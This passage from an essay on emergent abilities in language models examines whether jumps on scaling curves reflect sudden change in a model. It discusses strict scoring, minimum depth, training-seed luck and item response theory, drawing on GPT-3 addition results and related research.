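They also tested models immediately after enlarging them, before any further training. Widening usually lowered accuracy slightly and sometimes raised it slightly, which they attribute to randomness in the tests. Adding layers did more damage, but it was still minor. Accuracy then improved with further training. For example, when they enlarged the 3-billion-parameter model from step 48,000 of its run, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.2% over the further training.

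These averages could hide a jump on an individual task. Extra parameters might also let a network learn a task it could never have learned at its smaller size, which would make growth necessary for the ability. The Net2Net experiments are consistent with this. An enlarged image classifier reached the same final accuracy as a network that had been that size from the start, but sooner. The researchers concluded that a model's true size governs the accuracy training can reach. The enlarged network still needed further training to reach that accuracy.

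Growing a network may also affect which abilities it ends up with. Saunshi and colleagues reported in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) that MIDAS, which grows a network by repeatedly copying its middle layers, improves performance on reasoning tasks. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues reproduced the main result in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) and introduced a variant, LIDAS. At 1.7 billion parameters, the LIDAS model had the same loss as an ordinary model but solved 18.6% of a set of mathematical word problems, while the ordinary model solved 13.8%. On simpler reasoning exercises, the LIDAS model scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 34.8%.

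The evidence is mixed, however. At 360 million parameters, the MIDAS model did worse than the ordinary one on the simpler exercises. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding layers improved performance on such tests only when the researchers also made the training text harder as the model grew. These experiments still compare two learners, a grown network and an ungrown one. They suggest that a network's history can affect its abilities even when its final size and loss do not differ, but they do not show that a network gains an ability at the moment it grows.

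### Small models inside large ones

*MatFormer* (2023) describes how to train a single network that contains smaller working models. About 60% of a typical language model's parameters belong to blocks of units called feed-forward networks. The smallest MatFormer model uses the first eighth of the units in each block, and the others use the first quarter, the first half or all of them. Each training step selects one of the four sizes at random and adjusts the parameters that size uses. The largest language model in the paper has 850 million parameters and contains working models of as few as 582 million. Engineers can also combine different block sizes across layers to extract hundreds of models that nobody trained explicitly.

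A scaling curve through these nested models would come from one training run. But all the sizes exist together at every step of that run, and the small model does not turn into the large one as training goes on. The curve closely matches McTaggart's meridian, because the models are parts of one object and a difference between its parts at one time is not a change.

Nested models, unlike a family of separate models, allow synchronic emergence. If the full network could add and the smaller model inside it could not, the whole would have a property that this part lacked.

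Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, nested models of 12 billion and 23 billion parameters inside an NVIDIA reasoning model with 30 billion. All three come from the same checkpoint, but their scores differ:

| Test | 12 billion | 23 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.5% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.4% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
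| Tau Bench (airline customer service) | 24.7% | 38.7% | 43.3% |

A system using this checkpoint can also change size while it works on a problem. Using the 23-billion-parameter model to write the reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter model to write the answer gave the best balance of speed and accuracy over a wide range of time limits.

This allows a counterexample to the claim that a change of scale never coincides with gaining an ability. Suppose the 12-billion-parameter model cannot solve some problem and the 30-billion-parameter model can. When the system switches from the first to the second, it becomes able to solve the problem at the moment its size changes.

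When a system that runs part of a checkpoint switches to using more of it, it may be able to do something new. Whether this counts as a gain depends on whether we attribute the ability to the checkpoint or to the running system. The checkpoint gained nothing, because it contained the necessary parameters all along. The running system gained the ability, much as a person can read small print after putting on glasses, but it learned nothing and would lose the ability by switching back. GPT-3's addition curve does not show even this kind of switch, because its models were never parts of one system.

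### More computation while answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its operator can limit how many. Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the system counts the tokens, stops the reasoning at a limit such as 2,000 and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. If we plotted accuracy against the limit, every point could come from the same model. But the horizontal axis would not be model scale, because the number of parameters and the amount of training computation would stay the same.

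A network's design can also change computation and size separately. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) concerns networks that pass their input through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. On basic reasoning tasks, such a network did at least as well as an ordinary one with more parameters. Wang and colleagues used models in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. In one version, they doubled the number of experts without using more per token. In another, they used more per token without adding any. Neither version did as well as one with both changes.

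The points on a plot of accuracy against reasoning length come from separate attempts, and the model starts each one with the same parameters. If it can solve a problem in 8,000 tokens but not in 1,000, that was true before it made any attempt. So the trained model does not acquire this ability as the reasoning gets longer.

A single long attempt, by contrast, can change over time. It may have produced no solution after 1,000 tokens but a solution after 5,000, just as a person working on a word puzzle may lack the answer at first and find it later. This is not a jump across scale, because the model's size stays the same throughout.

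### Product lines and research fields

People sometimes say that GPT learned to do arithmetic between GPT-2 and GPT-3. "GPT" refers to a product line, which can persist even when new models replace all the old ones, as a football club outlasts its players. If no GPT-2 model could add three-digit numbers, then the line had no model that could do so in 2019 and had one in 2020. The line did change, and the change came with a larger model.

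A product line has an ability only in the sense that one of its models has it. A football club can become faster by signing a new striker, without any player learning to run faster. Successive models in a line may also differ in their training text and design, so we cannot assume that size alone caused a difference in ability.

GPT-3's scaling curve also does not show how the GPT models developed over time. OpenAI's researchers presented all eight models in the same paper, so the small ones were not an earlier generation.

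Much the same is true of a research field, such as the one that had no model able to pass the word-meaning test until Google trained the largest PaLM. The field exists both before and after the change, and the change may well coincide with an increase in scale, but the field has gained only a technique for making models that can pass the test.

### Surprise belongs to observers

The field also gained knowledge, some of it unexpected. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large model's loss much better than its specific abilities. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Each task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change rapidly while average error falls smoothly.

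One of their examples is GPT-3's three-digit addition, which they say "appears suddenly after several orders of magnitude of nothing". This fairly describes what a developer would see. Someone who had tested only the six smallest models would have had little reason to expect the largest to get 80% of the sums right.

The developer's surprise is an event in one subject, who expects failure and then sees success. But it happens when the developer reads the results, which may be long after training has finished, and it depends on what the developer already knew. If OpenAI had tested the largest model first, it might have been surprised by how badly the smaller ones did. Surprise is also part of the "aha" experience, but a person who solves a puzzle is surprised by their own solution, whereas GPT-3's researchers were surprised by the model's ability.

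Developers can also be surprised by a finished model without comparing it with a smaller one. Ganguli and colleagues discuss AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had adapted for fantasy role-playing. Players found that, with the right inputs, they could get it to discuss any topic. The model could do this before the players discovered it, so the discovery changed what they knew.

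The surprise still matters. Ganguli and colleagues worry that developers may release a model with harmful abilities that tests on smaller models did not reveal, and that risk exists whether or not any model changed suddenly. They treat sudden change in a single model as a separate matter, mentioning in a footnote that similar jumps have also occurred during the training of individual models, which researchers call "grokking".

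## What produces a jump across scale

A scaling curve can jump even if every model on it learned gradually. Researchers have traced such jumps to strict scoring, to tasks that networks below a certain size cannot perform, and to luck in training. Any of these can put a low score next to a high one on the curve without a sudden change in any model.

### All-or-nothing scoring

OpenAI's addition test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses simple algebra to show that such strict scoring can make steady improvement across model sizes look abrupt.

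They started from the smooth fall in loss with model size. As an illustration, they supposed that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss shrinks as N grows. The model then picks the correct token with probability

p = exp(−loss)

which rises smoothly toward 1. If an answer has L tokens and the model's errors are independent of each other, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two measures behave very differently:

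| Accuracy per token (p) | Whole answer correct (p^5) | Wrong tokens per answer, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

From each row to the next, accuracy per token rises by ten points and the average number of wrong tokens falls by half a token. But the share of perfect answers rises by only 5 points at the top of the table and by 41 at the bottom. A weaker model that gets 20% of its tokens right would get about one answer in 3,000 fully correct, so it could easily score zero on a test with 2,000 questions.

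Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. To test it, they had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required an exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, they report, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got answers exactly right more often than chance.

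The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues used Jason Wei's hand-assigned labels for BIG-Bench results and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives a model full marks on a multiple-choice question if it assigns the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks. When the researchers rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

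"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) created jumps on purpose in image-compressing networks of different sizes. The networks' average error fell smoothly as size increased. But when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger.

When a jump disappears under a different scoring rule, it is a property of the score. Switching rules does not change the models or their outputs, so it cannot change how any model learned.

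### What rescoring leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the choice of score, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize even this narrower claim in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look like just another step.

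Another objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues required too large a jump when they also searched BIG-Bench automatically. Their formula divides the range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, and the search counted only results above 100, according to Berti and colleagues. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. This weakens the automatic search but not the 92% figure, which relied on Wei's labels.

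Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, among small models that all scored near chance, the larger ones already had lower loss on the correct answers. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because it does not explain why the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning should suddenly get better. And on a few tasks, including modified arithmetic and translation from French to English, performance jumped even on metrics that give partial credit.

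Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-3's three-digit sums gives a similar picture. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, the smallest model would get about 11% of digits right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The 6.7-billion-parameter model would get about 21%, the 13-billion model 44% and the largest 93%. Accuracy per digit would therefore rise by 10 points while size increases more than fiftyfold, then by 23 points when size doubles. This estimate is crude, since many of the answers have four digits and GPT-3 does not always write one digit per token, but it suggests that strict scoring accounts for only part of the jump.

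Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested many checkpoints of each. On MMLU, the set of 57 exams in the survey by Wei and colleagues, and on a Chinese equivalent, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The same was true of the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the loss reached about 2.2 it was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving all four options equal probability.

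What survived the change of score was a threshold, though not a cliff. Past a loss of 2.2, performance climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also explain how such a threshold could appear on a curve against model size. If all models train on the same number of tokens, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Loss then reaches a threshold η at

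N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Models below the critical size finish training with a loss above the threshold and score at chance, while larger ones finish below it. But a smaller model can reach a lower loss by training on more text. Du and colleagues mention Meta's LLaMA models, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less training computation. The critical size therefore applies only to one model family and one amount of training.

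The survey by Berti and colleagues includes two other, contrasting results. Gu and others (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply with model size, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found only gradual curves on all twelve tests. But those models differed in design and training text as well as size. If each model family has its threshold at a different size, pooling the families could make many steep curves look like one gradual curve.

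A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, which seems right. The remaining jumps must reflect a real difference between models of neighbouring sizes, and we still need to explain where that difference comes from.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Some networks are too small for a task no matter how long engineers train them. GPT-3 and most other language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in information from other positions. If a task requires several look-ups, each depending on the last, a small network may have too few layers to complete them. Wei and colleagues suggested this as one possible reason for emergence.

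*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies a task of this type, called the retrieval problem. For example, a text states that Alice lives in Switzerland, that Bob lives with Alice and that Charlie lives with Bob, and then asks where Charlie lives. The model has to take three steps, from Charlie to Bob, from Bob to Alice and from Alice to Switzerland, and answer without writing them out.

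Muşat calculated how many layers a chain of D steps requires, using a simplified picture of attention. In this picture, each position starts with two pieces of information, a symbol and its place in the text. It can take in information only from a position with which it already shares a piece, and it then receives everything that position holds. In each layer, the stretch of the chain held at one position can therefore extend in both directions by as much as it had already covered, which at most triples its reach. After t layers a position holds no more than 3^t + 1 pieces. The last position needs 2D + 1 pieces to reach the answer, so the network needs at least

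t ≥ log₃(2D)

layers. Two layers can handle at most four steps, three layers at most 13 and four layers at most 40.

Real transformers probably need more layers than this. The formula allows a one-layer network for a single step, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that one layer is not enough for a standard version of the single-step task, unless the network is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that can do it. For longer chains, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a design that needs two layers for one step and six for sixteen steps. If an unproven conjecture is true, transformers of limited width cannot do this with far fewer layers.

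Trained networks may use their layers less efficiently. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that its models looked up the steps of a chain layer by layer, which suggests that the number of layers may have to grow in proportion to the number of steps. The paper's mathematical bound also allows a wider network to make up for having fewer layers. So there is no single agreed minimum number of layers, but all of these results rule out some combinations of depth and width for a given task.

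A network with enough layers may still fail to learn the task. Muşat trained 64 transformers with between one and eight layers to give only the final answer, and all of them failed even on chains of three steps. He trained another 64 to output every intermediate step as well. These learned the task, and later steps in the chain required more layers. In the 2025 study of multi-step reasoning, models needed 100 times the basic amount of training to learn chains of four steps, but only five times if they were trained on shorter chains first.

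Suppose a researcher plots the success of two-layer and four-layer networks on ten-step chains and finds a jump between them. Engineers fix the number of layers before training starts, so the two-layer network could never have learned to solve these chains. The four-layer network did learn to solve them during training, perhaps gradually. The jump is a property of the match between an architecture and a task.

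Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues, since a network without enough layers cannot solve the task under any scoring rule. It shows that a jump need not come from scoring, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the published curves. The smallest GPT-3 model had 12 layers, which by Muşat's formula would be enough for a chain of over 250,000 steps. The formula gives only a lower limit on the layers needed, and adding numbers is a different task, but nobody has shown that three-digit addition requires more layers than the smaller GPT-3 models had.

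### Luck in training

A scaling curve usually includes only one training run per model size. If two runs at the same size can end very differently, the curve may jump because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by repeating training hundreds of times.

They trained small transformers on two simple tasks. In the counting task, a network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it added long numbers, starting with the last digit and using markers that showed which digits belonged together. At each network size, the researchers used 250 different seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They then tested the networks on longer problems than they had seen. The addition networks trained on problems up to length 35 and were tested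 at length 40, while the counting networks trained up to length 30 and were tested at 60.

At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks solving most of the longer problems, others almost none, and few in between. The networks in both clusters had the same size, design and type of training data. The researchers also drew ordinary scaling curves, using one seed for all sizes. For counting, the curve jumped sharply with seed 93 but rose steadily with seed 205. Someone who tried only one of these seeds would have reported an emergent ability with seed 93 but not with seed 205.

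The clusters also make the mode and the mean change differently with size. The mode is the most common result at a given size, so a single run is likely to land near it. On the addition task, the mode jumped from failure to success at the size where successes began to outnumber failures, much like a published emergent ability. The mean over all the runs rose more gradually. So did the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs, apart from a sudden improvement between two and three layers. Usually, a small increase in size made success somewhat more likely and successful networks somewhat more accurate.

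In the counting task, the chance of success did not always increase with size. As the networks became wider, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered, but accuracy among the successful networks, those that got at least half of the answers right, kept rising. The mean fell because fewer networks had learned to count on longer problems. A researcher looking only at the mean might wrongly conclude that wider networks had become worse at counting.

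These tests required an exact match, so the scoring might have created the clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured each network's loss on the token it did worst on in each answer. This loss improves slightly when a network improves slightly. The addition networks still formed two clusters. The counting clusters were more blurred, with the failures spread over a wide range.

The two clusters appeared abruptly as networks grew. The smallest addition networks all failed on longer problems, but once networks had three layers, or two attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel) in each layer, some runs did very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Similarly, no one-layer network learned to count beyond its training length, however wide it was, although all did almost perfectly at lengths they were trained on. But the smallest size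 at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did. Training only one network of each size would often have overestimated this threshold, because small networks that could have learned the task happened not to.

### From small networks to language models

Training a large language model 200 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each model's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained the model further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements, though an appendix gives 20 per mixture for some of the larger model's results.

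When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster. At more than 20%, every model scored at least around 25%. The larger model reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture. The models' losses on the exam questions also formed clusters, but their losses on the training text had a single smooth peak.

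A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%, so ignorance of history or law alone doesn't explain scores near zero. Models with those scores had failed to produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The experiment mostly separated models that had relearned the answer format from models that had not, and only those well above 25% had clearly recovered some knowledge too.

Another experiment tested how networks turn English statements into questions, which usually means moving a verb to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that has learned the correct rule moves "does", the main verb's auxiliary. A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training text fitted both rules. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer networks scored around 70%, which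 means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had settled on the wrong rule, so adding layers widened the spread of scores.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend to large models. Zhao and colleagues trained tiny networks from scratch on artificial tasks. The 80 versions of a Qwen model all started with the same trained lower layers, which further training then adjusted, so they differed less at the outset than 80 models trained from scratch with different seeds would. They were also recovering an ability that the original model already had, which may be easier or harder than gaining it for the first time.

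Studies of complete training runs report different results. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports random emergence in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. But *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, reports largely stable performance on standard tests across seeds. Both results can be true. Scores on many standard tests improve smoothly with size, and those scores may not form clusters. *PolyPythias* also summarizes the runs by their median and the range of the middle half, and a small group of failures could fall outside that range.

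### An invented example with five sizes

A made-up case shows how easily luck can produce a clean jump. Imagine models of five sizes and a task that each training run either learns completely or does not learn at all. The probability of success rises evenly with size:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a run succeeds | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

No size is special here. With hundreds of runs at each size, average scores would rise in a straight line, close to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

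Now suppose a team trains one model of each size, as developers usually do. The result shows a single clean jump if all the failures come before all the successes. For a jump between sizes 2 and 3, the first two runs must fail and the other three succeed, which has a probability of

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.198

A jump between sizes 3 and 4 is equally likely. Jumps between sizes 1 and 2 and between sizes 4 and 5 each have a probability of about 0.085. The four probabilities add up to 0.567, so about 57% of such curves would show one clean jump from 0% to 100%. About 41% would drop at least once as size increased, and in the remaining 2% all five models would succeed or all five would fail.

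The location of the jump would mean little. If two teams repeated the experiment and each found a clean jump, they would find it in the same place only 29% of the time. One team might report that the ability emerges at size 2 and the other at size 4, even though they used the same designs and methods.

Suppose the first team's jump falls between sizes 2 and 3. Its size-2 model failed, but another run at that size with a different seed would have had a 30% chance of success. Its size-3 model succeeded, with a chance of about 50%. The probability of success changes with size, but each successful run could still learn the task gradually. A jump of this kind depends on the distribution over training runs and on which runs the team happened to carry out.

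### Several causes on one curve

Strict scoring, minimum capacity and luck can all affect the same curve. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest networks always failed, and somewhat larger ones succeeded only with some seeds. Answers were scored by exact match, so nearly right answers got no credit.

Researchers can try to separate the causes by rescoring the same answers with partial credit, varying the number of layers while keeping other things fixed, or repeating each training run with new seeds. Rescoring takes little compute, and for GPT-3's arithmetic it has already shown that small models were better than their exact-match scores suggested. Repeating the runs takes much more compute. OpenAI's published curve has one run per size, so we can't tell from it whether a second 13-billion-parameter model would also have got 8% of the three-digit sums right, or 1%,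 or 40%.

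## What differences in ability say about a single individual

Psychologists have long drawn curves in which each point represents different people. Suppose 1,000 pupils take the same mathematics test on the same morning, and a researcher plots how often pupils at each level of ability solve one question. The curve may stay near zero for the weaker pupils and then climb steeply. The steep part does not show that any pupil learned something, because the pupils on either side of it are different children.

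We can read GPT-3's addition curve in the same way, treating the eight models as candidates who sat the same exam. This analogy fits the curve better than a comparison with insight does. But people also use differences in ability to explain what one individual did, for example by saying that Einstein found his equations because he was so intelligent. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such explanations work.

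### Steep questions

Educational testers use item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question, or item, correctly. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. The exponential function is written exp. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty of the item has a 50% chance. For two items of difficulty 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

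| Ability θ | Item with a = 1 | Item with a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.993 |

The people are the same in both columns. Almost everyone with an ability of −1 fails the item with a = 5, and almost everyone with an ability of 1 succeeds, while the item with a = 1 separates them much less. Nobody's ability changes in either case, and the formula has no variable for time.

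Scores on a test of steep items can rise gradually with ability if the items differ in difficulty. Take five items with a = 5 and difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A person with an ability of −1 gets 12% of them right on average, a person at −0.5 gets 30%, and a person at 0 gets 50%. If all five items had a difficulty of 0, the same three people would average 0.7%, 8% and 50%. Three-digit sums are probably similar in difficulty, which may be one reason why GPT-3's addition curve is so steep.

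### Scoring AI models like exam candidates

Researchers now score AI models with a formula of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They then searched for the values that best fitted all the results at once. This allows them to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

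Ho and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit to item response theory. It differs mainly in using a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The slope α then depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, as in the five-item example.

The scale is relative, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its "high" setting, has 2.65. A single number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the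 formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores.

The formula also shows how a steady rise in capability could produce a steep scaling curve. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capability against the natural logarithm of training computation within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the slopes averaged 0.168. At that slope, ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units of capability. If that increase is centred on the difficulty of a benchmark with α = 1, the score rises from 45% to 55%. On an imaginary benchmark with α = 10, the same increase raises the score from 13% to 87%. The average slope is uncertain because each family had only four models and the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

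GPT-3's addition scores do not fit this picture exactly. For each tenfold increase in computation, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(P/(1 − P)), rise by about 1 between the smallest model and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, by about 8 between that model and the 13-billion model, and by about 3 from there to the largest. If capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, these rates would be equal. The scores of the smallest models are imprecise, because the smallest got only three of its 2,000 sums right. Even so, no single value of α would fit all eight models well, so the logarithm of computation is at best a rough measure of a model's ability to add. We can still treat the models as separate candidates.

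### One person's chances or a crowd's

Even the P in the formula can be read in two ways. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with an imaginary John, whose intelligence is well below average. The model gives people at his level a 70% chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly.

A model's estimate that John has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly may mean that he would succeed in about seven out of ten attempts if he forgot each attempt before the next. Or it may mean that 70% of the people at his level always get the answer right and 30% always get it wrong. The test results would look the same in both cases. To draw conclusions about John from group data, researchers have to assume that the model has the same form within each person as between people, which Ellis and Van den Wollenberg called local homogeneity.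 They showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the rest of the model. Borsboom and colleagues add that nobody can test it on people, because that would mean wiping a person's memory between attempts.

Researchers can put one sum to a finished language model 100 times and count the right answers, because its parameters stay the same however often someone questions it. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it should give the same answer every time. GPT-3's score of 8.4% at 13 billion parameters would then mean that the model reliably solves 168 of the sums and reliably fails on the rest. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may solve some sums on one attempt and not on another. Researchers can learn from such repetitions how a finished model behaves, but not how it came to behave that way or how larger models behave.

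### What Einstein's intelligence explains

Ability is a latent variable, which researchers infer from test results and cannot observe directly. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in a latent variable such as intelligence may cause differences in average scores between groups of people. But they deny that the usual data support causal claims about any one person, such as the claim that Einstein's position on the intelligence scale caused his answers.

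The argument starts from the premise that a cause and its effect must vary together. Striking a match can cause a fire because the match was first unlit and then lit. But in a study where each person takes the test once, each person has one constant position on the ability scale. Einstein's position, for example, doesn't vary, so it can't vary along with his answers.

Borsboom and colleagues think that the counterfactual "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" is really a comparison between people. One could otherwise use it to argue that intelligence causes an individual's score, since causes support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. On their account, we believe the claim about Einstein because we know that less intelligent people score lower, and we imagine him replaced by one of them. In their extreme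 example, Einstein has the intelligence of a fruit fly. He would then fail the test, but we would learn only about the difference between humans and fruit flies, not about how Einstein's mind works.

Making one person taller has the same effect on their reach as a height difference between two people. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the top shelf of the library. We could check this by giving him platform shoes, which would let him reach as high as someone naturally that tall. Nobody has shown that a change in one person's intelligence has the same effect as a difference in intelligence between two people.

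Borsboom and colleagues also imagine Einstein working on an intelligence-test item, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, suddenly has the insight that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account of his thinking includes perception, memory and the insight as a step toward the answer. It does not include intelligence, because that concept describes how people differ, and calling Einstein highly intelligent compares him with others.

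A full account of how a model got a sum right would trace the digits through its layers. The fact that the model outscores a smaller one would not be one of the steps.

### Must a cause act within someone?

In a 2015 article, *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejected the idea of a cause that works only between people. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) sets out and replies to Weinberger's argument.

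Borsboom reports an argument by Weinberger that uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. Weinberger argued that if a variable is a cause in a whole population, it must be a cause in at least some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must therefore accept that changing at least one person's intelligence would change that person's scores.

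Borsboom concedes that the argument is plausible in practice, but he thinks it has a gap. A position on a latent variable is relative to a population. If John scores 1 on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that means only that he is above about 84% of people. We could move him to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by leaving him alone and making everyone else more intelligent, so that the population's mean rises by one standard deviation. If we also express his test score relative to other people's, it falls as the model predicts, even though he hasn't changed.

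Such claims are common where people compete for ranks. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would not have worn it if he had finished second. That could have happened if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster.

Borsboom calls this interpretation neither desirable nor plausible, since researchers who study the effect of a drug on depression want to know what it does to patients, not to rankings. He claims only that logic does not require us to read such effects as effects on individuals. Logic does require that reading for smoking, because whether John smokes does not depend on how many other people smoke. A claim that smoking causes cancer therefore has to be about what would happen to smokers.

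Some researchers avoid the dispute by treating a latent variable as a summary of test results rather than a cause of them. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, argue against this when researchers want to explain why scores on different tests are correlated. But they agree that results from a single point in time cannot establish the causal structure. For example, the correlations among A, B and C can be the same whether A influences B and B influences C, or B influences both A and C. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing B and seeing whether A changes.

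Ho and colleagues' capability scores for AI models are safest to read as summaries. GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 helps predict how it will do on a new benchmark, much as a student's school average helps predict an exam mark. But the score doesn't explain why GPT-5 solved a particular problem, because it adds no information to the results from which the researchers calculated it.

### "Had this model been larger"

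A model's size is a better candidate for a cause than its capability score, because engineers can choose the size. They can train the same design at two sizes on the same text and compare the results. Pearl's theory requires this kind of intervention, and nobody can perform it on intelligence. It is reasonable to make the causal claim that the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model could have added three-digit numbers if it had been larger, and the scores of the 175-billion-parameter model support that claim.

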